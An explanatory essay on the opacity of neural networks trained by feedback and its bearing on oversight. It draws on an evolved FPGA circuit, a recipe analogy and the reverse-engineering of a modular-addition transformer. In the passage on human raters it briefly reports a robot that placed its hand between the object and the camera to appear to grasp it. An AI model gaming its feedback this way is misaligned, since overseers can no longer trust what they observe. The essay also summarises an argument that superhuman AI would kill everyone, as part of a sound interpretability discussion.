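# Why neural networks trained by feedback are hard to interpret, and what that means for oversight

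## How a network is trained, and what it would mean to understand one

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output using simple arithmetic and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine whether a network labels photographs or writes prose. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets their values. It scores the network's outputs, changes the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can have trillions of weights, according to Quanta Magazine's 2025 article *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. In the article, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg likens creating such models to growing tomatoes.

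People can therefore see every number in such a system and still not know why it does what it does, a problem called opacity. Interpretability research is the attempt to explain in human terms what a trained network computes. Much of the interest in it comes from concern about oversight, which is people's ability to find out what a system is doing and why, and to correct or stop it.

### Two ways to get a tic-tac-toe player

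In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes the ordinary way to make a computer play tic-tac-toe. The programmer, who has to know how to play, writes explicit instructions such as "when moving first, take the top left corner" and "when moving second, take the middle if it is free." The alternative is to search for a good player. The programmer specifies only the form of a solution (the moves so far go in, a legal next move comes out), scores candidate players at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and keeps whatever wins. Someone who plays badly can still get a strong player this way.

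When the candidates are neural networks of the same design, they differ only in their weights. Nine numbers represent the board: 1 for an X, −1 for an O, and 0 for an empty square. Suppose these numbers feed 18 neurons, which feed nine outputs, one per square, and the highest output decides the move. That makes 9 × 18 + 18 × 9 = 324 weights. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The number it passes on is its activation. Inputs of 1, −1 and 0 with weights of 0.5, −2 and 1 give 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 2.5, so the activation is 2.5. If the middle weight were 2, the sum would be −1.5 and the activation would be 0. Larger networks add other operations, but much of their computation has this form.

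Suppose both programs reliably block an opponent who has two in a row. The hand-written program has a line of code for this, and deleting that line stops the blocking. In the network, the blocking results from 324 multiplications taken together, and no single weight has to correspond to it. There may well be some orderly method in those numbers, but it is unlabelled because nobody put it there.

### One weight, updated by hand

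Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Gradient descent computes, for every weight at once, which small change would lower the loss, and then makes that change. The smallest case has one weight, *w*, and predicts the output as *w* × *x*, where *x* is the input. (The usual classroom version, as in Middlebury's *ML1* course notes, adds a constant to the prediction and averages the squared error over many examples, but the method is the same.) In one training example, *x* is 2 and the correct output is 10. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say *w* = 3.

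1. The model predicts 3 × 2 = 6.
2. The loss, here the squared error, is (6 − 10)² = 16.
3. If *w* rose to 3.01, the prediction would be 6.02 and the loss about 15.84. The loss falls roughly 16 times as fast as the weight rises. Calculus gives the exact slope: 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16.
4. The procedure moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of it. With a fraction of 0.05, the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8.

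The prediction is now 7.6 and the loss is 5.76. Another round gives a slope of −9.6, a weight of 4.28 and a loss of about 2.07. Further rounds move the weight closer to 5, where the loss is zero. A person can understand the finished model at a glance because it only multiplies its input by five.

When there are many weights, the procedure calculates such a slope for each one while holding the others fixed. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Cotra points out that with billions of weights, trying random tweaks and keeping the good ones would take too much computation. Google's *Linear regression* course page explains that for a linear model like the one above, gradient descent finds the weights with the lowest possible loss. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, which stack many layers of neurons. Two runs of the same code from different random starts can end in different weights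 with similar scores, so the training code alone doesn't show which solution a run reached. How a solution forms during training is also unclear.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest source of feedback is a set of correct answers. ImageNet, a collection of images, pairs each picture with a label that a person supplied. Cotra describes the label for a corgi as a list of a thousand numbers, with a 1 in the position for "Corgi" and 0 everywhere else. The network outputs a probability for each position, and the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the label.

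Predicting text needs no labelling, because existing text already contains the answer. The network receives a snippet and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly a token, which is a word or part of one). Training then adjusts the network to make the actual next word slightly more likely. This simple objective specifies almost nothing about how the network should make its predictions. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, gives the example of text like "73+37=110". No network can memorise every possible addition, so one that continues such text well in general must have some way of adding. The objective doesn't specify that the network should learn to add, or what method it should use.

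The remaining source is reward. In reinforcement learning the network acts, receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody supplies the correct output. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) illustrates the difference with the board game Go. One kind of training gives the system feedback on whether a move was right, and the other gives feedback only on a broader target, such as winning the game. For language models the reward may come from people who compare answers, usually through a second network trained to imitate their judgements. It may also come from an automatic grader that checks, for instance, whether a final answer is right or whether code passes its tests. A score for the whole answer does not by itself show which steps contributed to it.

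A language model typically goes through all of these. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it on example conversations, which serve as correct answers, though it is still learning to predict the next word. Reinforcement learning on rewards generally follows. SE Gyges argues that an LLM remains "autocomplete" throughout, including in later training. That description fits training on example conversations but not reinforcement learning, where the model has no existing text to complete and instead receives a score for text it produced itself.

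### What people know about a trained network

Developers know the architecture (which neurons feed which), the training code, the data and the objective, because someone had to write or collect them. The philosophers Duede and Davey observe in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) that students in a first machine-learning course often write the gradient calculation themselves. Developers also have every weight and can record every activation while the network processes an input. Duede concedes in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that a deep network is fully transparent in a purely mathematical sense.

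They do not know the procedure that the weights carry out. SE Gyges asked a chatbot for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter. The chatbot produced a poem about bees because that was the request and because its training data contained poems and writing about bees. But SE Gyges could not say how the numbers inside the chatbot produced that particular poem.

Duede and Davey make a good case that the sheer number of steps does not fully explain why a neural network is hard to understand. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved by computer that four colours are enough for any map, if no two neighbouring regions may share a colour. Their program checked 1,834 cases and ran for more than a month, and no human can survey the resulting proof. Yet its procedure was short enough to follow, so Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program was doing and could in principle have named the case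 and the stage of the check at any moment. Duede and Davey then imagine a network trained to sort graphs (the mathematical form of such maps) into four-colourable and not. It has never made a mistake, and after a minute it classifies all 1,834 as four-colourable. An observer could perhaps tell which graph the network was processing, but not how it was classifying it, because nobody has a comparably short description of its procedure.

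It is an open question whether every network has an explanation smaller than the network itself. SE Gyges predicts that large, highly optimised systems will not have one. This is a guess, but if it is right, some of their opacity is permanent.

### Opacity, secrecy and lack of expertise

People also call a system a black box for reasons that have nothing to do with training. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three reasons. A company or government may keep the system secret. The people it affects may lack the technical knowledge to read it. Or the system may optimise over so many dimensions at once that its workings do not match the scale and style of human reasoning, which makes it hard to understand even for experts with full access.

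Müller's example of the first kind of opacity is a bank that rejects a credit card application and tells the customer only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out the reasons if it wished. Disclosure would solve that problem, and an expert adviser could help a customer who received the code but could not read it. Neither helps with the third kind. Even when a developer publishes every weight, as some do, the specialists who download them still do not know what procedure the weights encode. Müller uses the term "deep opacity" only for cases where even experts' best efforts could not remove the opacity.

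Within this third kind, transparency takes different forms. Philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three levels, with examples mostly from ordinary scientific software.

Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system follows. Appel and Haken had it for the program they used to prove the four-color theorem. Users of a big climate model may not have it, because programmers have patched its many sub-models together with local fixes that have no theoretical motivation. These fixes can change what the whole model computes.

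Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew what calculation they wanted and ran it in two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that the field hadn't known about.

Run transparency means understanding one particular run of a program, on the actual hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its measurements. Studying the program would not reveal the corruption. It also would not reveal skewed input, such as skewed arrest records used to score someone's risk of reoffending.

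Creel argues that any of these can be present without the others. A trained network mainly lacks the functional level. She allows that in a small network one could trace each neuron's response to an image, and so know in a sense how the code works. Duede and Davey, who call her functional level "algorithmic", are stricter and count the structural level as missing too. Their reading seems better for large networks, because it is hard to know how code realises an algorithm when nobody knows what the algorithm is.

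### What an overseer could mean by "understanding"

An overseer might want to predict a network's behaviour, including on inputs that nobody has tried. The only general way to get a prediction from the weights is to run the network. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed in 2016 that a model is "simulatable" if a person can work through its whole calculation for an input in reasonable time. The 324-weight player might qualify. Creel objects that following one input to one output is not enough, because the easiest path through a system may be trivial, such as an immediate error message. A good test record also supports prediction, as long as new inputs resemble the tested ones.

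LIME, a 2016 tool that Creel discusses, explains an opaque system's decisions one at a time. It queries the system on inputs similar to the case in question and fits a simple linear model to the answers. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneeze, headache and no fatigue. Doctors can use that list, and a strange item on it can expose a bad correlation. But the diagnostic system reached its decision by weighing hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. LIME accurately summarises how the system behaves near one case, but it doesn't show how the system reached the decision. A strictly faithful explanation would have to identify what caused the output.

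In the most demanding sense, understanding a network means being able to write out its procedure as steps that a programmer could implement, check and change. One of Creel's cases shows that an overseer can learn something real about a network and still be far from this. Google researchers wanted to know what an image network had learned about dumbbells, so they started from random noise and kept altering it towards whatever the network rated as more dumbbell-like. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training pictures had an arm holding it. They had found a fault and a likely cause in the data, but they could not easily say which group of neurons to modify. Creel notes that the typical remedy is to retrain the network with pictures of dumbbells on their own.

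Some uses of an opaque network don't require any of this. Duede describes mathematicians who trained one to predict an algebraic property of knots from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, which was reason enough to look for a connection. They worked out which geometric properties mattered most to the prediction, then framed a conjecture whose justification did not depend on the network. Duede and Davey similarly accept machine-written proofs, provided that a transparent proof-checker checks them. Both cases depend on a separate way to establish that the result is right, and a doctor who must act on a diagnosis today may not have one.

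For oversight, prediction matters most before a system goes into use, when someone has to decide what it may do unsupervised and the worrying situations are the ones no test has covered. Explanation of a single output matters once something has gone wrong or someone contests a decision. Müller stresses that people who ask "why?" here want a justification, and a plausible but false account will lead them to fix the wrong thing. An overseer who could rewrite the procedure could remove a fault directly, instead of retraining the system and testing again in the hope that the fault is gone. They could also look for behaviour that no input has yet triggered.

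## A pancake recipe and an electronic circuit improved only by scoring

Training keeps whatever changes improve a score. A pancake recipe illustrates the results of this procedure on a small scale, and an electronic circuit from the 1990s, which its designer later took apart, illustrates them in a real machine.

### Six quantities and a taster

Suppose someone who can't cook wants to make a good pancake. The recipe has six quantities: flour, milk, baking powder, vanilla essence, the temperature of the pan and the cooking time per side. A taster scores each pancake from 0 to 10, without comment. This person changes one quantity at random, makes another pancake, and keeps the change only if the score rises.

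The first recipe has 200 g of flour, 200 ml of milk, 2 g of baking powder and 5 drops of vanilla essence, cooked at 220 °C for 3 minutes per side. It scores 3. Seven rounds might go like this:

| Round | Change | Old score | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Milk from 200 to 300 ml | 3 | 5 | Keep |
| 2 | Vanilla from 5 drops to none | 5 | 5 | Undo |
| 3 | Time from 3 to 1.5 minutes | 5 | 7 | Keep |
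| 4 | Flour from 200 to 260 g | 7 | 4 | Undo |
| 5 | Baking powder from 2 to 8 g | 7 | 8 | Keep |
| 6 | Temperature from 220 to 180 °C | 8 | 5 | Undo |
| 7 | Time from 1.5 to 3 minutes | 8 | 6 | Undo |

The vanilla essence is so old that it has no flavour left. In round 2 the cook left it out and the score stayed the same. This was evidence that the vanilla did nothing, but the rule keeps a change only if it raises the score, so the cook put the vanilla back. Anyone reading the finished recipe would assume it was there for a reason.

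The pan is also too hot and the cooking time too short, and these two errors roughly cancel. The cook corrected only the temperature in round 6, which left the pancake raw in the middle, and only the time in round 7, which burned it. Suppose that 180 °C and 3 minutes together would score 10, but changing either one alone always lowers the score. The cook will never reach the better recipe, because that requires changing both at once. The recipe is stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no permitted change improves although a better one exists.

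A person who studies the finished recipe by varying one quantity at a time runs into the same problem. They would find that a cooler pan gives a worse pancake and conclude that 220 °C is the right temperature for pancakes, when it is right only in combination with a time of 1.5 minutes.

We can tell from a score of 8 that this recipe beats one that scored 7, but we can't tell why, even from the final six numbers. *Learning from feedback*, a chapter of the online textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses a related comparison in which people can judge a dish by its taste without knowing how to cook, and a chef can use their verdict to cook better. But a chef would form a theory of what went wrong. The cook in the pancake example only follows the rule, so he or she has no theory of why the final recipe works.

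### A circuit evolved to tell two tones apart

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a search of this general kind to design an electronic circuit in the mid-1990s. The hardware was a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small cells that software can rewire by writing bits into the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Each cell could combine signals from its neighbours with a simple logical function, pass signals straight through, or do both. Specifying all 100 cells took 1,800 bits, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible configurations, a number with 542 digits.

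The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock or a timing component, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle lasts 1 millisecond for the lower tone and 0.1 milliseconds for the higher. Many people thought the task was impossible.

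The search ran as follows.

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order.
3. It measured the output voltage during each burst and calculated a score.
4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents that it chose by rank, often splicing two strings together and flipping on average 2.7 bits in each.
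5. It returned to step 2 with the new generation.

Thompson didn't need to know how to build the circuit, but he needed to know a good deal about how to score it. The score was proportional to |*k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings)|, so it rose as the responses to the two tones moved apart. He chose the two constants, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. When he set both to 1, these useless circuits earned a little credit and the search got stuck on them, much as the recipe search got stuck on the hot, quick pancake. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

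The best of the 50 random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and only measurement noise lifted its score above zero. After 220 generations, the best circuit was basically copying its input. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone and mostly low for the 10 kHz tone. At generation 2,550, it produced waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer." By generation 2,800, the output had switched to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so reversing the response did not change the score. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and another thousand generations brought no visible change. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

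### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Tracing the wiring back from the output ruled out about half of them. A program then picked cells at random and fixed each one's output at a constant value. If performance fell, the program released the cell, and otherwise it left the cell fixed. This is like cooking without the vanilla to see whether it matters, and leaving it out for good if it doesn't. The process left only 32 cells.

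Even this test missed the effect of certain cells in the top-left corner. Fixing each one did too little harm for the program to detect, but once it had fixed them all, the circuit was clearly worse. Thompson had to settle these cases by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant degraded the circuit. In the most striking case, a cell near the bottom right sent its function's result to none of its neighbours, but holding that result constant severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced the ones next to them through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

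Engineers normally design circuits to prevent this. Thompson explains that nobody could design a circuit on paper while considering every physical interaction on the chip. Designers therefore split a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. Conventional circuits are understandable partly because their designers had to understand them. The search only loaded and scored candidate circuits, which didn't require anyone to understand them, so nothing kept their parts separate.

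The circuit also depended on the part of the chip and the temperatures used during the search. When Thompson moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C range that had occurred during the search, but when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, both outside that range, the output occasionally jumped to the wrong level for a moment.

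This is unsurprising, since the score had measured performance only on one patch of silicon in one laboratory. To fix this, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. That would make the circuit work under a broader range of conditions, but it would not make it easier to read.

### What the later analysis explained

The popular version of the story ends with the circuit unexplained. Science Frontiers (1998), for example, reported that Thompson admitted he had no idea how the device worked. He and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much more about it in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*.

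They began by drawing the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates, and found that it had three parts. Whenever the input is high, the feedback loops in the first two parts freeze within 20 nanoseconds, while the third holds the output steady. When the input drops, the output settles within 200 nanoseconds at the correct level for the pulse that just ended, which lasts about 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one.

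This is odd because the circuit responds to the length of a period during which it appears to do nothing. Thompson and Layzell checked for activity in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin, including at least one from every feedback loop, and saw no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too brief to observe from outside, and it detected none.

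Thompson and Layzell did explain what happens when the input drops. The first part starts to oscillate, and its first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation depend on how long the pulse was. The other two parts convert that difference into a steady output, a step the researchers reproduced in simulation. The unconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of these signals, where they fine-tuned sensitive delays. Changing those delays in simulation produced faults like those from interfering with the cells.

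They could not find what stores the length of the pulse. Neither a simulation of the whole circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. They ruled out several candidates, including self-heating, and guessed that some unidentified capacitance on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. The circuit's ancestry also suggested that its behaviour depended on the physical chip. The first ancestor to respond to frequency had the same logic diagram as its predecessor, which did not respond to it. The two circuits differed only in details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell ignored. Such an input has no function in the logic diagram, like the vanilla in the recipe, but some change of this kind made the difference on the chip.

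Thompson and Layzell's partial explanation still helped them judge whether the circuit might fail after a long delay. An oscillating circuit can run normally for a long time and then change its behaviour, which a five-second test would not reveal. But this circuit returns to the same fixed logical state every time the input goes high, so they judged such failures highly unlikely. No test score could have given them that assurance, and they got it without knowing how the timing worked. Such analysis doesn't always succeed. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell and another researcher, Jon Bird, often couldn't understand the oscillators they had evolved.

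### Where the comparison with neural networks breaks down

Flour, milk and heat had names and known effects before the search began. A cook might look at 220 °C and 1.5 minutes and suspect that the short time offsets the high heat. A weight has only a position in the network. A contributor to Communications of the ACM describes an image classifier that recognises dogs, although nobody can tell what its internal nodes represent. Thompson's circuit falls in between. Every cell had a documented logical function, but the circuit also relied on effects that the documentation left out.

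Training a network also involves much less guessing. To estimate how the score responds to each of six quantities, the cook would need to make six extra pancakes. A network's developers know every operation between its weights and its loss, so gradient descent can calculate the slope for every weight at once, meaning how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. Applied to the recipe, it could lower the heat and extend the time in the same step, and so reach the better pancake if a path of gradual improvements leads there. It can still get stuck where every small adjustment makes the score worse. A slope shows which way to move a weight but not what the weight contributes to the finished procedure, so a better search does not by itself produce a more readable result.

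Scoring of this kind comes late in a language model's training. In pretraining, the model gets the actual next word at every position in the text, which is far more informative than a taster's mark out of ten. In a well-known analogy by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, learning from unlabelled data is the base of a cake, learning from labelled answers is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) extends the analogy to the sourcing of ingredients and the baking.

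Feedback from raters is more like the pancake example than the circuit one. Raters, like the taster, can score only what they perceive. CeSIA describes a system that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, in each of which a person chose which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. In another case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to have succeeded.

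Another difference is that gradient descent seems to favour simple solutions among the astronomically many that fit the training examples, a view supported by both theory and evidence. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function. Simple functions tend to have more such settings, because they leave many weights free to vary without much effect, so training is more likely to find a simple function. If this is right, a trained network is less arbitrary than a recipe found by luck.

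Thompson thought a similar effect might explain why the working core of his circuit was so small. Searches like his can drift towards circuits that random mutations are less likely to damage, and one way to get there is to have fewer cells that matter. Yet even this core of 32 cells could not be fully explained. A solution can have few working parts and still use them in ways that no engineer would think of. And even if training favours simple solutions, the simplest fit to the training data may not be the behaviour developers wanted.

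A recipe found by luck can be explained, either by its writer or by someone else. Chemistry can explain why baking powder makes batter rise, even if the recipe's writer knew no chemistry. Interpretability researchers hope for comparable explanations of trained networks. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* takes the opposing view. It argues that these networks are complex systems with countless weak connections between huge numbers of components, and that few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. This is a good reason to expect the work to be hard, but it doesn't show that useful explanations are out of reach. Thompson and Layzell found several useful explanations for a circuit, though they never identified its central timing mechanism.

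Finally, software can be hard to read without any search. The climate models that Creel describes, with their accumulated patches, are one example, and compiled programs, the raw instructions that a computer executes, are another. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, compares a network's weights to a compiled program. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he explains that a reverse engineer who wants to understand one instruction must also know what is in the memory it operates on. In a network, activations play the role of that memory. But a compiled program normally has source code that a person once wrote and understood, even if it has since been lost, and nobody has ever had the equivalent for a trained network.

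### "Grown, not built"

Olah prefers a biological comparison to a cooking one, and says on the podcast that people grow neural networks rather than make them. In his comparison, the architecture is a scaffold and the training objective is the light the network grows towards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopts the phrase in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A developer sets the conditions of training but not the mechanisms that result, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water, the sunlight and perhaps a trellis, but not the exact shape of the plant.

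Training can organise a neural network's weights into mechanisms that nobody listed beforehand. The circuit illustrates this, but the pancake recipe does not, because a recipe with six quantities still has six quantities after any amount of tasting.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more on the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They write that engineers failed to craft AI and eventually succeeded in growing it, and conclude that developers do not get what they train for. One of their analogies is the peacock's tail. They argue that if evolution ran again in very similar circumstances, the result would be wildly different.

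Olah's experience with networks suggests more regularity than that. He reports that curve detectors turn up in every vision network people look at, and in monkeys too. His explanation, which he calls "wild speculation", is that some ways of dividing up the world are simply natural. Recurring parts would make interpretability easier, because what researchers learned from one network would help with the next. But they would not show what a whole system does in an unfamiliar situation, which is what matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion.

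On the book's website, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare networks with machines whose builders know what every gear is for. They write that all interpretability work so far has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding. They say they did not calculate this figure, so it is only their opinion of how large the gap is. Much of engineering also falls short of this standard, as the climate models show.

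Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reviews the book. The reviewer accepts that developers cannot design models to follow human instructions predictably, but argues that if living things and societies are too complex for anyone to predict in detail, a superhuman AI would face the same limit and have to rely on slow experiments, as people do. The reviewer adds that developers can already change a model's behaviour through instructions or further training. Thompson's circuit is a small precedent, since another 100 generations repaired it after the move although nobody at the time knew how it worked. However, people can rely on this kind of repair only to the extent that the test confirming it is reliable.

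The cognitive scientist Sean Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* He likes that it acknowledges people's role. People grow plants and create language models, but they did not make dark matter, which they also don't fully understand. The metaphor also conveys that people can set the conditions without controlling the result. However, he objects that it does not convey what people fail to understand, or why.

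Trott identifies two gaps. The first is between what models are trained to do and the additional abilities they acquire. He imagines engineers training a machine of cogs and levers to produce certain patterns of exhaust fumes, then finding that it has learned to drive. The second is between having a model's weights and knowing how they produce a given behaviour, which Soares also points to in an interview with Yascha Mounk. By contrast, Trott doesn't understand how a toaster oven works but assumes that someone does.

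Trott prefers to drop the metaphor and say that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but not always why it ends up doing other things or how it does them. This wording is more useful because the two gaps call for different investigations. Both gaps appeared with Thompson's circuit. The search scored it only on continuous tones, but Thompson and Layzell discovered that it also responded correctly to the length of a single pulse when they tested it on inputs the search had never used. They had to examine the chip's internal workings to learn how it did so.

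## A small network that taught itself modular addition

Thompson and Layzell explained much of their circuit but never found what stored the length of a pulse. Researchers have explained a small neural network trained on arithmetic more fully, partly because mathematicians already understood the task.

The task is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12), where 12 is the modulus. Addition modulo 113 is the same on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 = 7 (mod 113). A programmer could write this in one line that adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more.

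### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. It had one layer and, going by the dimensions in the paper, roughly 226,000 weights. It received two numbers and an equals sign, then scored each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest-scoring answer counted as its output. Each number came in as a bare symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

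There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, it had memorised them but still failed on the test pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes, then rose to nearly 100%.

Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, also in small transformers. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers suspected that the transformer design caused grokking, until others found it in different kinds of network.

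In these experiments, grokking depended on weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised on this task without it or a similar constraint. Once a network gets all its training pairs right, the loss barely changes its weights, but weight decay still favours solutions with smaller weights. A general method of adding needs less total weight than thousands of memorised answers. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared, and performance on training and test pairs improved together.

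### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network places the numbers around several circles and adds them by rotation. Each circle has its own frequency, *k*, and the step from one number to the next is *k*/113 of a full turn. Counting from 0 to 113 therefore goes round the circle once at frequency 1 and 14 times at frequency 14.

To add *a* and *b*, the network does the following.

1. For each frequency, it looks up the cosine and sine of the angles 2π*ka*/113 and 2π*kb*/113. These are the coordinates of the two numbers' points on the circle (2π is a full turn).
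2. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The results are the coordinates of *a* + *b*. The wrapping round takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the same point.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). This equals 1 when *c* is correct, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.
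4. It adds up these cosines over all its frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

A modulus of 7 is small enough to work by hand. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The point for 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the point for 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. Those are the coordinates of 2. Steps 3 and 4, with frequencies 1 and 2, then give these scores:

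| Possible answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but the answers 1 and 3 score only 0.38 lower. Frequency 2 gives both of them low scores, so adding it widens the lead to 1.60.

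With 113 numbers, a single frequency separates the correct answer from the closest wrong ones by a much smaller margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

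A programmer would be unlikely to add whole numbers this way, but the method suits a transformer's parts. A table of input weights holds the cosines and sines. The network's 512 neurons and its attention heads, which pass information between positions in the input, do the multiplication. The last weights carry out steps 3 and 4. Only two of the four attention heads help with the multiplication, while the other two mainly amplify the values from the input table. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay kept those values small and that these two heads compensate for it.

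### How the researchers checked the explanation

To test this explanation, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output scores one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did not. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the other components had been making the scores slightly worse.

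The explanation also predicts that the weights connecting the 512 neurons to the 113 answers consist of just ten patterns, a cosine wave and a sine wave for each of the five frequencies. A reconstruction from those ten patterns left out less than 0.55% of the real weights, measured by overall size. When the researchers deleted the ten patterns from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than if it had given every answer an equal chance.

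They then found that a simple formula with one frequency closely matched the activations of each of 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing all these activations with values from the formulas increased the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with different frequencies. One of them used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

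This work took what the researchers call "significant amounts of manual effort", even though the network had only one layer and one skill. A commercial language model, which has to add among many other tasks, is far harder to analyse. It also helped that the mathematics of the task was well known. Someone unfamiliar with these identities might have seen waves in the weights and not known what they were for.

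Nanda and colleagues say they "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) disputes this. Step 2 needs products, and a single neuron cannot multiply one of its inputs by another. Nanda and colleagues showed that the layer as a whole produces these products, but not how. In Creel's terms, they had functional transparency, because they knew the algorithm, but their structural transparency was incomplete. Even so, no one has nearly this much transparency into a large network.

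### What changed while the test score stayed flat

Once they knew the five frequencies, the researchers could go back over the training run and measure when the network began to rely on them. They computed the loss with only those frequencies kept in the output, and the loss on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed.

During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its scores on training and test pairs barely changed. From about 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers. Test performance jumped only in this last period, after the network had learned the general method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such a jump as the moment when "a slowly forming mechanism becomes visible to the metric."

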